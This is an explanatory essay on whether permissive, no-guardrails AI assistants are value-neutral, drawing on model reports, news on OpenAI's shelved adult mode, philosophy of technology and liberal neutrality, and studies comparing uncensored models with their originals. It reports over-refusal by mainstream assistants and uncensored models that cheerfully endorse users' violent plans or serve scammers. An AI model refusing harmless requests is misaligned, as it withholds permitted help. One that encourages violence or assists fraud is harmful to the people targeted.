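# Is a permissive, no-guardrails AI assistant value-neutral?

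## What is a permissive assistant, and who says it is neutral?

A permissive assistant is an AI assistant that its developers designed to carry out nearly any request, with few or no refusals, warnings or age limits. The best-known assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are not permissive. They decline some requests, including requests for help building a bomb, because their developers use guardrails, a general name for any measure meant to limit what an assistant will do.

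Some developers and users object to guardrails on grounds of neutrality. They say that an assistant that refuses requests imposes its maker's morality on the user, while one that refuses nothing imposes no values and leaves every judgement to the user. Testing that claim requires some knowledge of where an assistant's behaviour comes from, especially its refusals.

### How an assistant gets its behaviour

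An assistant starts as a program that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict text. Developers call this stage pretraining and the result a base model. A base model can continue almost any kind of document. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024), in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, mention news articles, web code from the 1990s and forum posts about fictional romances, and add that a model with this range is often hard for an ordinary user to control. Given a question, a base model may answer it or produce more questions, because lists of questions are also a kind of text.

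In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of requests and suitable answers, until it responds to instructions as a helpful assistant would. Many refusals originate at this stage. Large companies employ large numbers of workers to teach models when and how to decline, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report carried by Michigan Public. The models still answer some harmful requests, and users complain that they refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

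The company running a model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. Teknium and colleagues give the example of an instruction to answer every request in pirate speak, but a system prompt can also set a subject to avoid or a point of view to take. Models differ in how closely they follow these instructions. The Hermes 3 models, which Teknium and colleagues built at Nous Research, are meant to adopt whatever world view the system prompt indicates, and the largest of them does not reliably act as a helpful assistant when the system prompt is empty. Whoever writes the system prompt for such a model supplies a good part of its outlook.

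Companies also place filters around the model, which are separate programs that check incoming requests or outgoing answers. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found that the filter in front of the model stopped 794 of them, while the model itself refused 790.

Users and outside developers can also change some settings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults, which apply when the user chooses nothing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates the difference with two requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a fixed rule forbids it, and no instruction can override that rule. If a user asks the assistant to make fun of them, it should generally do so, because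 the policy against abusive language is only a default. Some defaults, such as tone, can change on a hint from the user, while others, such as truthfulness, should change only when the user explicitly says so.

Developers combine these measures deliberately. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence in depth, with safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. A company can therefore put a model that never refuses behind a strict filter, so that the assistant refuses some requests even though the model does not. Some people who argue for permissive models want this arrangement.

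### Three kinds of permissive assistant

The most permissive assistants are uncensored models that people run on their own computers. They exist because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes information. Anyone can download these models and alter them or train them further so that they seldom refuse, and the original developer can't see what happens next. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one recent method when Michigan Public published the NPR report, up from about 600 in 2024. Little is known about how people use them. The legitimate uses mentioned in the report include cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The other uses it mentions include pornography, scam calls and an Islamic State supporter asking about explosives.

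A permissive assistant can also be a commercial service, in which a company runs the model on its own machines and chooses to set few limits. Nous Research offers Hermes 4, the successor to Hermes 3, through a chat website and as a download. Among the larger companies, xAI went furthest in this direction in 2025, at least on a test in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The test used 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models tend to refuse, and another model counted the refusals. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.3. All of these models are now old, and the team that wrote the test also made the top-scoring model, so the scores are better evidence that companies differ than of their exact ranking.

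An adult mode is narrower than a permissive assistant because it lifts only some of a service's restrictions, and only for users the company believes are adults. OpenAI planned such a mode for ChatGPT.

These differences matter for the neutrality claim because the company's role varies. A developer who publishes a model for download loses control of it. A company that runs a permissive service could add a filter at any time, so leaving it out is an ongoing choice. A company with an adult mode has to decide what adults may unlock and what stays off limits to everyone, which is hard to describe as taking no position.

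### What the proponents say

Nous Research comes closest to claiming neutrality outright. It announced Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned", where "aligned" refers to the behaviour and values that training gives a model. In the earlier report on Hermes 3, Teknium and colleagues explain that their training data encourages the model to follow instructions exactly and neutrally, unlike commercial models that "may refuse instructions on moral grounds". "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", they write. Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier* says Hermes 3 should align to each individual's needs and wants.

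Teknium and colleagues argue that guardrails belong in the larger systems that people build around a model, since a model has very little power to act until someone connects it to something. They claim neutrality for the model, not for the whole system.

Even so, Teknium and colleagues reversed the scoring in three of the 32 categories on the Hermes 4 test, so that a refusal earned credit. The three categories cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The scoring does not show how they trained the model, and few people would object to the choice of categories. But the team describes its model as neutral, and this scoring is still a judgement about which requests an assistant should refuse.

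The developer Eric Hartford made a broader case in *Uncensored Models* (2023). Hartford first explained that the open models of the time refused requests because their makers had trained them on answers written by ChatGPT, which reflected OpenAI's judgements. Hartford described those judgements as in line with American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive lean, and then made four arguments.

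- American popular culture is only one culture. Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have a model of their own, and there is no "one true correct alignment" that could serve them all.
- Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist needs villains who do terrible things, some adults enjoy erotic role-play, and a person can be curious about a dangerous subject without any intention of acting on it.
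- A model that runs on a person's own machine should obey that person. "It's my computer, it should do what I want", Hartford wrote, with a comparison to toasters, knives and other household tools.
- People who want to build their own alignment need something to build on, and only a model without alignment can serve as the base.

Little of this depends on neutrality. If every group gets a model that suits its own outlook, the result is many value-laden models, and the uncensored model is just a step towards them. The point about novelists supports fewer and better-placed refusals, which is compatible with keeping some. The ownership argument is about who has the right to decide, so if it holds, it applies as much to a model with strong opinions as to one with none. It is also much weaker when the model runs on a company's computers. Only the argument about a base to build on depends on the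 uncensored model being close to blank, and researchers can test whether it is.

Hartford also conceded that OpenAI's alignment was "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and thought popular services open to the public were clearly right to resist giving dangerous answers. In the post, Hartford defended the existence of uncensored models alongside restricted ones, but did not recommend that everyone's assistant be uncensored, and held users responsible for whatever the models produced.

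Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing guardrails, put more emphasis on power when speaking to NPR. Weidmann called AI models "tools", comparable to a search engine, and objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Michigan Public quotes Weidmann as arguing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing structure of power will become permanent. This again is an argument about who should decide what is acceptable. A person could agree with all of it and still think that every model, restricted or not, leans one way or another.

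### Sam Altman and the adult mode

The most prominent statement came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose assistant does refuse some requests. In October 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults from December, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". Within days, critics including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the businessman Mark Cuban objected. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He compared the plan to the age rating of films, and said the company wanted to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good.

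Altman said OpenAI would still not allow content that harms others and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently. His remark about moral police therefore roughly meant that the company would restrict harm to other people and otherwise leave adults to run their own affairs. That is a respectable position with a long history in liberal thought, but it still involves moral judgements. Two months earlier, in an August podcast, Altman had expressed pride that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar".

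OpenAI postponed the adult mode from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and on March 25, 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) collects the reported reasons. Investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside". Some employees could not reconcile the project with OpenAI's mission, and one senior employee left over it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the mode and that one of them warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age-estimation system also misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI said that there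 was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment to AI, and that it wanted to concentrate on its main products.

Most of these reasons concern risk and money and don't affect the claim of neutrality. The engineers' difficulties are more relevant to it. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and lifting that restriction was itself a training problem. When engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which The Next Web reports were hard to filter out. In this case at least, the company had to build permissiveness, which meant deciding which sexual content the model should produce and which it should avoid.

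*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, describes the adult-content mode as postponed without a date but not cancelled, and there seem to be no reports of a launch as of September 2026. Meanwhile, *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was introducing a stricter version of ChatGPT for every user it could detect was under 18.

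In its March essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI says it does not want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also describes deciding what "helpful and safe" means as "inherently value-laden decision-making". The two statements are compatible, since a company can try to make few moral judgements on its users' behalf while admitting that it must make some. But anyone who accepts that admission can't also claim that a designer can avoid value choices altogether.

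### Three claims in one

When people call a permissive assistant neutral, they may be claiming any of the following, and often all of them together:

- **The model carries no values.** Its answers do not lean towards one moral or political outlook, or one idea of how to live.
- **The designer makes no value choice.** By declining to restrict the assistant, the developer stays out of moral questions and leaves them to users.
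- **The user is respected.** Doing what people ask, without refusing or lecturing, treats them as adults who can run their own lives.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model may lean politically because of the text it learned from, even if its developer never intended it to. A developer may choose permissiveness for openly moral reasons, as Altman did in appealing to the freedom of adults, and may treat users with respect in doing so. The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can measure whether a model's answers lean. Whether a designer can avoid value choices is a philosophical question, because it depends on what counts as a value choice. What respect requires depends partly on the state of the person asking, and law and medicine have a good deal of experience with that subject.

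An assistant that never refuses may still not leave the judgement to the user, because it can encourage what the user proposes. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some altered models keep a "bubbly persona" and greet a user's plan for violence as a great idea. The encouragement worried Hunter more than the information did. This is one researcher's impression rather than a measurement.

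### The savings request

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a message sending all their savings to someone they met online. The user says nothing else about the person or what the money is for.

The assistant could write the message without comment, refuse, or write it and point out the signs of fraud: the recipient is someone the user met online, the sum is everything the user has, and the money may be impossible to get back. A strictly permissive assistant would write the message without comment, because it rarely warns or refuses. According to the neutrality claim, this is the only response that doesn't judge the user's plan.

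A criminal may have been deceiving the user for months, or the user may be paying for a house they are about to share with a fiancé they met on a dating site four years ago. A refusal might save a victim, but it would insult someone whose relationship is real. It might also save nobody, because the message is short and the user can write it without help. Adding the signs of fraud would briefly irritate someone in a real relationship, but it would tell a victim something the criminal has worked hard to hide.

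Which response is right depends partly on autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own judgement. The refusal overrides the user's judgement. It is less clear whether the silent message supports autonomy when that judgement rests on someone else's lie. The right response also depends on decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person can have it for the weekly shopping but not for a transfer of this size, or have it in the morning and lose it during a crisis that night. The assistant sees only the typed request, and both people may have typed the same words.

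## Can any design be neutral, and in what sense?

Hartford compared an uncensored model to knives and toasters, household tools that do what their owner wants. People have long said the same of technology in general. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a remark attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that a hammer "doesn't care" whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry thinks that algorithms, too, are never good or evil in themselves.

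Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis and seldom defend it. Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech is the main exception. In a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill", Pitt argued that technological artefacts contain no values at all. People have values, and artefacts are things they use. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument as follows:

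1. An artefact contains values, in any sense worth discussing, only if someone can identify those values from the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values from an artefact.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt never defends the first premise directly, but it fits his definition of a value as an endorsement of some preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. If values are motives, a value that nobody could detect would make no difference.

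Pitt supports the second premise with the example of the overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, near New York. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the beaches. Historians dispute this claim, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Pitt asks Winner's supporters to point to the racism on the blueprint. They can point to the height of the bridge, but Pitt argues that nothing on the page marks that number as a value any more than the depth of the roadbed, and that the finished bridge is just stone and pavement. He also asks whose values an artefact would contain. A university's president may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players may see it as a route to a professional career.

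The "trivial sense" in the conclusion is that every human decision involves values. Engineers who choose a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling have weighed cost against safety. Pitt accepts that the ceiling reflects their choice, but thinks we learn nothing special about ceilings from this.

### Miller's replies

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. Miller's objection to the first is that a built-in value often works best when nobody notices it. Some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping there, but most passers-by don't notice this. Heyndels seems right to object that a value can be hard to notice and still be identifiable, so the bench example does not refute Pitt's first premise.

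The bench counts more strongly against the second premise, because anyone who wonders what the bars are for can work it out. Miller thinks people generally identify values by looking for the reason behind a feature. Winner, for example, began his inquiry by wondering why the overpasses were so low. Sometimes designers write the values down. Miller mentions a computer game for teaching girls to program whose design documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values.

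Miller then offers a sufficient condition, the Values-Principle. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars on the bench meet the condition if their only plausible purpose is to keep sleepers off. A council that said the bars help elderly people to stand up would be disputing the third requirement.

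Miller answers the triviality objection by arguing that values built into material things last. Moses's bridges kept out buses long after American attitudes to race had shifted, and making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging up much of it. This reply applies better to downloaded models than to a company's own service, where the company can quickly replace the model.

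Heyndels also concludes that Pitt is wrong, but for a different reason. Pitt finds no values in a bridge because he looks at it as a physical object, with a weight and a shape. That kind of description also leaves out the difference between a working hammer and a broken one. People make artefacts to do a job, so an artefact's function is part of what it is. Investigators can find out what that function is, and in some cases the function is itself a moral matter.

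*Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014) gives the standard example, a sea dike. The dike exists to protect people from floods, and that function is hard to separate from the value of safety. The paper contrasts the dike with a knife, whose function is to cut. That function is quite separate from any good or evil that someone does by cutting.

So even these opponents of the value-neutrality thesis do not dispute that the knife is neutral. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* contain values, and as Heyndels notes, one value-laden artefact is enough to refute that claim. The refutation does not show that every artefact is value-laden. Hartford can still call the toaster neutral, but the question here is whether an assistant is like a toaster.

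### Is an assistant like a knife?

The assistant contributes much more to the savings request than a knife contributes to what its user does with it. The user types one sentence, and the assistant writes the message. The user hasn't specified whether it should be warm or businesslike, urgent or unhurried, mention what the money is for, or ask the recipient to confirm that it arrived, so the assistant's output settles all of this. The assistant is more like a tool when the user specifies more, and someone who dictates every word and wants only the spelling corrected is using something close to a typewriter.

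Neutrality is hardest when the assistant gives advice. Suppose the user asks, "Should I send it?" An answer about the signs of fraud gives weight to the risk, and an answer about trust and commitment gives weight to the relationship. Covering both at equal length suggests that the two considerations are about equally strong, which may be false. Declining to advise is a refusal, which a permissive assistant is supposed to avoid. Weidmann's comparison with a search engine fits better than a comparison with a knife, because a search engine has to rank results. Miller cites search engines as a technology that changes how people form beliefs without their choosing it.

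A defender of permissive models could reply that nobody designed the slant in such an answer, since it came from the text the model learned from. This is a fair reply to Kroes and van de Poel, who say that an artefact embodies a value when it can promote that value because its designers made it to do so. An accidental slant does not meet that condition. But Miller thinks unintended results may reveal what makers tacitly assumed about their users, as when an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels agrees that harmful functions nobody intended can make an artefact value-laden. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also rejects the neutrality thesis, but finds shortcomings in accounts that rely on designed properties. There is no agreed test for whether an unintended slant makes a model value-laden. Whether anyone intended the slant makes little difference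 to the user, and researchers can measure it either way.

The Values-Principle gives a clearer result for guardrails than for their absence. When a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with self-harm, the function is to protect people, the training produces the behaviour, and it is hard to think of another reason for it. (Miller's condition speaks of physical features, and a model is a set of stored numbers. Miller argues that content and the material that carries it are not sharply separable, which Heyndels finds unconvincing as an answer to Pitt.)

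A permissive model's function is to carry out whatever the user asks. Hartford wants this partly on the moral ground that a machine should obey its owner. But a model that seldom refuses is also more useful to novelists and security researchers, and a developer might want it for that reason alone. The features then have another reasonable justification, so the condition isn't met. Since the condition is only sufficient, failing to meet it doesn't prove the model neutral.

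The comparison with tools cannot take the argument much further. Being a tool does not by itself make a permissive assistant neutral, and Pitt's critics have not shown that an assistant is value-laden just because somebody built it. "Neutral" needs a more exact definition, and political philosophers have put more work into finding one.

### Four senses of neutrality

Many liberal philosophers think the state should be neutral between its citizens' different conceptions of the good, which are views about what makes a life worth living. Perfectionists disagree, because they think some ways of living really are better than others and that the state may sometimes promote them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes several rival versions of the neutrality principle. For example, one forbids the state to promote the good without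 its subjects' consent, while another forbids it to justify its actions by appealing to views about which reasonable people disagree.

The most useful set of distinctions for judging a design comes from the political philosopher Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). A state has certain intentions, adopts a policy because of them, and can expect the policy to have certain effects. People who call a policy neutral may have any of these in mind, and intentions divide further into aims and justifications. That makes four senses:

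- **Neutrality of aim:** the state does not act in order to make one conception of the good more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification:** the state's fundamental reason for the policy is not a judgement about the worth of a conception of the good.
- **Neutrality of effects:** the policy does not in practice make some conceptions of the good more successful than others, compared with some suitable baseline, unless the state offsets the difference.
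- **Neutrality of treatment:** the policy accommodates rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever becomes of them afterwards.

Patten uses an established church to show why neutral intentions are not enough. Suppose legislators give only one religion official status. They do not know whether it is true, and they do not think its way of life is better than any other. They choose it because most citizens belong to it, and they expect citizens to respect a state that shares their religion. Their aim is a more effective government, and their justification is that effective government is desirable. Both are neutral by Patten's definitions, yet an official preference for one religion is clearly partial.

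Hardly any policy is neutral in its effects, so judging neutrality by effects instead would rule out far more than establishment, which helps the favoured church at the expense of the others. When a state protects basic liberties, people can leave dull or unpopular ways of life, and those ways of life lose members. When it distributes resources fairly, people with expensive tastes find them harder to satisfy. Liberals do not think the state owes anyone compensation for these effects.

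Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment. If a state taxes the goods that one way of life depends on at 15 percent and those of its rival at 25 percent, it treats them unequally, even if nobody changes how they live as a result. Equal treatment can also have very unequal effects. Suppose a local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Hundreds of people want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never get a game together. Patten still counts the policy as neutral, because the authority gave both groups the same right to the field.

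### From a state to a company

The four definitions apply fairly easily to a company. A developer also has aims and reasons, and its policies have effects and treat people equally or unequally.

The obligation to be neutral carries over less well from governments to companies. Patten derives it from fairness. A town that builds an expensive lacrosse stadium with general taxes forces people who don't care for lacrosse to pay for other people's hobby. A company can't tax anyone, and a dissatisfied user can often go elsewhere. Patten holds that governments have a general reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. A small company selling a niche model is arguably closer to an individual than to a government. A Catholic developer, for example, may build a Catholic assistant for people who want one.

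Companies may have a stronger reason to be neutral if a few of them run the assistants that nearly everyone relies on. For Patten, the strength of the state's reason to be neutral depends partly on how much a policy reduces people's opportunity to live by their own conception of the good. It seems reasonable to apply the same measure to companies, which gives some force to Weidmann's worry about a "very small set of entities". But if a company advertises its assistant as neutral, others can test that claim whether or not the company had a duty to be neutral.

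### The savings request in four senses

The savings request involves two conceptions of the good. People who prize prudence would keep a reserve against bad luck, while people who prize devotion would stake everything on another person. Suppose a company adopts each of the three responses in turn as its rule for all such requests.

| Response | Aim | Justification | Effects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
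| Write the message without comment | Neutral, unless the developer wants to promote self-reliance | Neutral, but disputed | Not neutral | Neutral, but disputed |
| Refuse | Neutral if the aim is to prevent fraud | Neutral if the reason is theft; not if it is the folly of the plan | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| Write it and point out the signs of fraud | Neutral if the aim is to inform | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral if other risky transfers get similar warnings |

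Whether a design is neutral in aim or justification depends more on the developer's reasons than on the assistant's response. A company may refuse because criminals steal from people in this way, which implies no judgement on devotion, or because it thinks only a fool would give everything away for love, which does. Similarly, a developer may have its assistant write the message without comment because comments annoy customers, or because the developer believes that people who rely on nobody's advice live better lives. The assistant would respond the same way for either reason, so a user could not tell from the response whether the design was neutral in either sense.

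The warning is most neutral in its justification, because its facts matter to both ways of life. Even a devoted person who gives everything to a fiancé wants the fiancé to be real.

None of the three responses has neutral effects. Writing the message makes both the devoted life and the fraud slightly easier, and a victim of the fraud may then lack the money to live as they wish, prudently or otherwise. A refusal slightly hinders real couples as well as victims. A warning will sometimes delay a genuine transfer. None of these effects is large when the user could write the message unaided. Almost every policy fails this test of neutrality, so failing it is a weak criticism of either a permissive or a restrictive design.

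The three responses differ in treatment. A company that carries out every request resembles the authority that opened its field to any sport, since all users have the same right and nobody asks their purpose. This equal treatment is probably the best interpretation of the claim that a permissive assistant imposes no values. It is a real property that many restrictive assistants lack.

The verdict is open to dispute because some people want an assistant that objects. A recovering gambler might want one that argues when asked to help place a bet. If the gambler can switch the objections on, the assistant accommodates that way of life too. If the developer has removed them so that no instruction can bring them back, the assistant suits people who never want an objection better than people who sometimes do. Treating requests equally also doesn't guarantee that the resulting text is neutral. An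 assistant could accept every request for a love letter or a resignation letter and still write one kind with more enthusiasm.

A refusal treats the two ways of life unequally if the same assistant would help a prudent user put all their savings into a house. The company could answer that it is targeting a crime and has nothing against devotion. That may be true of its aim, but the legislators who established a church also had a neutral aim. The unequal treatment may still be justified. Patten's neutrality is a weighty consideration that others can outweigh, and preventing the loss of someone's life savings may well outweigh it.

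Whether the warning is neutral depends on how widely the company applies it. Patten notes that a fire service is compatible with equal treatment because people of nearly every outlook want their buildings saved. Fraud warnings could be compatible with it too, if users also received them about doubtful investments and charities. A company that warned only people in online relationships would be singling out one group. The criminal whom the warning disadvantages has no complaint, since on Patten's view the state has no reason to be neutral towards a way of life that is hostile to other people's self-determination.

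### Can a design be more or less neutral?

A developer might accept all this and say that neutrality comes in degrees. No assistant is perfectly neutral, but one that pushes its users very little is more neutral than one that pushes them a lot.

The philosopher Joseph Raz is a leading critic of state neutrality. According to Iwasa, in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz uses a stricter notion of neutrality than other liberals do and argues that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. Part of the argument is that helping someone and not helping them can each be neutral or non-neutral.

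Which design is closer to neutral depends on the starting point, as the savings request shows. Compared with a world without assistants, refusing is neutral because it leaves the user exactly where they were, while an assistant that writes the message takes part in the plan. But if the comparison is with an assistant that writes everybody else's messages, refusing is a hindrance because it withholds an ordinary service from one person.

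Raz's conclusion seems too strong, at least for neutrality of treatment. A state that taxes rival ways of life at 15 and 16 percent treats them less unequally than one that taxes them at 15 and 25 percent. Likewise, an assistant that adds a warning to one kind of request treats its users less unequally than one that refuses such requests altogether. These comparisons work because they use one sense of neutrality and one baseline. Engineers who try to make models more even-handed need to specify both before they can say whether they have succeeded. Raz's argument does rule out a general claim that one assistant is more neutral than another, made without specifying the sense or the baseline.

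### The value behind neutrality

The table lists the justification for the silent response as disputed. Suppose the developer's reason is the one proponents usually give, that users have a right to run their own lives. This reason is neutral on Patten's definition because it doesn't rank devotion above prudence or the reverse. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection to John Rawls suggests that this judgment is too lenient toward the developer.

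Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it or their conception of the good. He meant this ignorance to make the choice fair. Nagel replied that the set-up already favoured a liberal, individualistic conception of the good. On that conception, the best thing anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", as long as it does not violate other people's rights.

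The same objection applies to an assistant that leaves every judgement to the user. In some families, nobody parts with their life savings without consulting relatives. Some religious communities expect members to take such a decision to an elder, and many people think that a friend who notices signs of fraud and keeps quiet is a poor friend. To all of them, an assistant that writes the message without comment has taken a side, because it treats the decision as one person's business alone, which they deny.

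Patten answers Nagel by giving up the claim that neutrality has a neutral justification. People often stay neutral for partisan reasons. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden, which is also staying out. A state can likewise be neutral between conceptions of the good because it values what Patten calls fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning that everyone should have a fair chance to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. Patten openly describes this as a liberal value and defends it as a good one, so Nagel's point that neutrality rests on a value is not an objection to Patten's account.

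Other philosophers want more than this. According to the abstract of *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Charles Larmore criticises John Stuart Mill's liberalism for resting on the disputed value of individuality. Larmore asks for "a neutral justification of neutrality", meaning one that reasonable people could accept whatever their view of the good life.

A permissive developer could try to give a neutral justification for refusing nothing. The most obvious one, that people will never agree on what an assistant should refuse, isn't neutral, because people also disagree about whether it should refuse anything, and a rule of refusing nothing decides that disagreement against those who want guardrails. A purely commercial justification would avoid this problem, since a company that drops its guardrails to save money hasn't judged anyone's way of life. But as the example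 of the established church showed, a neutral justification proves little about whether the policy itself is neutral.

Patten's reply is the better defence, and any developer of a permissive assistant can use it. But a developer who uses it gives up the claim to impose no values, and has to say something like "we impose one value, self-determination, and we think it is the right one". Altman came close to saying this when he appealed to the freedom of adults. Self-determination needs an argument in its favour, just as a policy of protecting people from fraud does. The developer can no longer dismiss a company with guardrails by saying that only that company has values.

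Self-determination may not be a reason for silence either. The description of *Neutrality, Political* in New York University's archive suggests that the kind of neutrality to want depends on the deeper values behind it, and for Patten its extent depends on them too. Patten defines self-determination in terms of fulfilling the conception of the good that a person actually holds. The user with a real fiancé is doing that, and a message without comment serves them well. The user whom a criminal has deceived is trying to build a life with someone who does not exist, and an assistant that writes the message without comment helps to defeat that aim, even though it follows the request. A developer who cares about self-determination therefore has a reason to make the assistant mention the signs of fraud and to leave the final decision with the user.

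## What values remain when a model stops refusing?

The claim that a permissive model has no values assumes that a model's values are mainly in its refusals. Researchers have tested that assumption by looking for values in answers where the model refuses nothing and by comparing uncensored models with their originals.

### Values in ordinary answers

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied conversations that people had with the company's assistant, Claude, during one week in February 2025. They started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. A Claude model then read each one and labelled the values in Claude's answers. The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape the answer.

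The labels covered 3,307 distinct values, from "clarity" to "filial piety". Only 1.4 percent of the conversations contained no labeled values. Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0 percent of the conversations, a figure that includes refusals.

Nearly all the values appeared in conversations where Claude was not resisting the user. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who complains that their job doesn't match their role. Suggesting that they reshape the role favours personal agency, while suggesting that they use the time to learn new skills favours professional growth. Both are reasonable advice. When people asked about their relationships, Claude was especially likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Both are common themes in modern counselling, but some families would put duty or patience first.

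Claude also stated its values more openly when it resisted or redirected a user than when it went along, which may be why people associate an assistant's values with its refusals. In a supportive answer, the user has to infer them from what the assistant recommends, what it puts first and what it leaves out.

A defender of permissive models could object that the most common labels were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which are closer to good workmanship than to a view of how to live. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't cover "healthy boundaries". Using Claude models to judge Claude also carries some risk, because a model trained to be helpful may identify helpfulness too readily. Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8 percent of the time.

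However, Claude is not a permissive assistant, and these versions of it are old. To find out what happens when a model stops refusing, researchers need to compare it with an uncensored version of the same model.

### The same model with and without refusals

People can train most of the refusals out of a published model. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested how much of a model's political outlook this also removes, using two topics, the status of Taiwan and the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and teaches at National Taiwan University. Chinese regulations require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, so a user in Taiwan might install an uncensored version of a Chinese model hoping to avoid the Chinese government's view.

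Ko compared two models, Bolt from the American company NVIDIA and one from the Chinese Qwen family, with uncensored versions made by other people. The test used 22 pairs of statements: 16 contrasted Taiwan's account of its own status with Beijing's, three contrasted the documented record of 1989 with the official Chinese account, and three were controls with similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The models answered yes or no to each statement in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Software converted the Traditional text to Simplified one character at a time, so the two Chinese versions had the same wording.

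The score is the average probability that a model says yes to Taiwan's side, minus the probability that it says yes to Beijing's. A model that always agreed with Taiwan would score +1, one that always agreed with Beijing would score −1, and one that did not separate the two would score 0. These are the scores on the 16 pairs about Taiwan's status:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
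| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Removing Qwen's refusals changed its answers about 1989. The original refused in 23 of its 27 answers to open questions on the subject, and the uncensored version never refused. The original was about as likely to agree that the army fired on civilians as to agree that it didn't, whereas the uncensored version clearly favoured the true statement, that the army did fire. Scores on the three pairs of statements about 1989 rose from around zero to between 0.42 and 0.67.

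The uncensored Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. In its open answers, it still used official Chinese names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", as if they were its own. Asked in Simplified characters, it leaned towards agreeing both that the events were a "counter-revolutionary riot" and that they were a peaceful movement for democracy. It now discussed the subject, but much of what it said was still Beijing's position.

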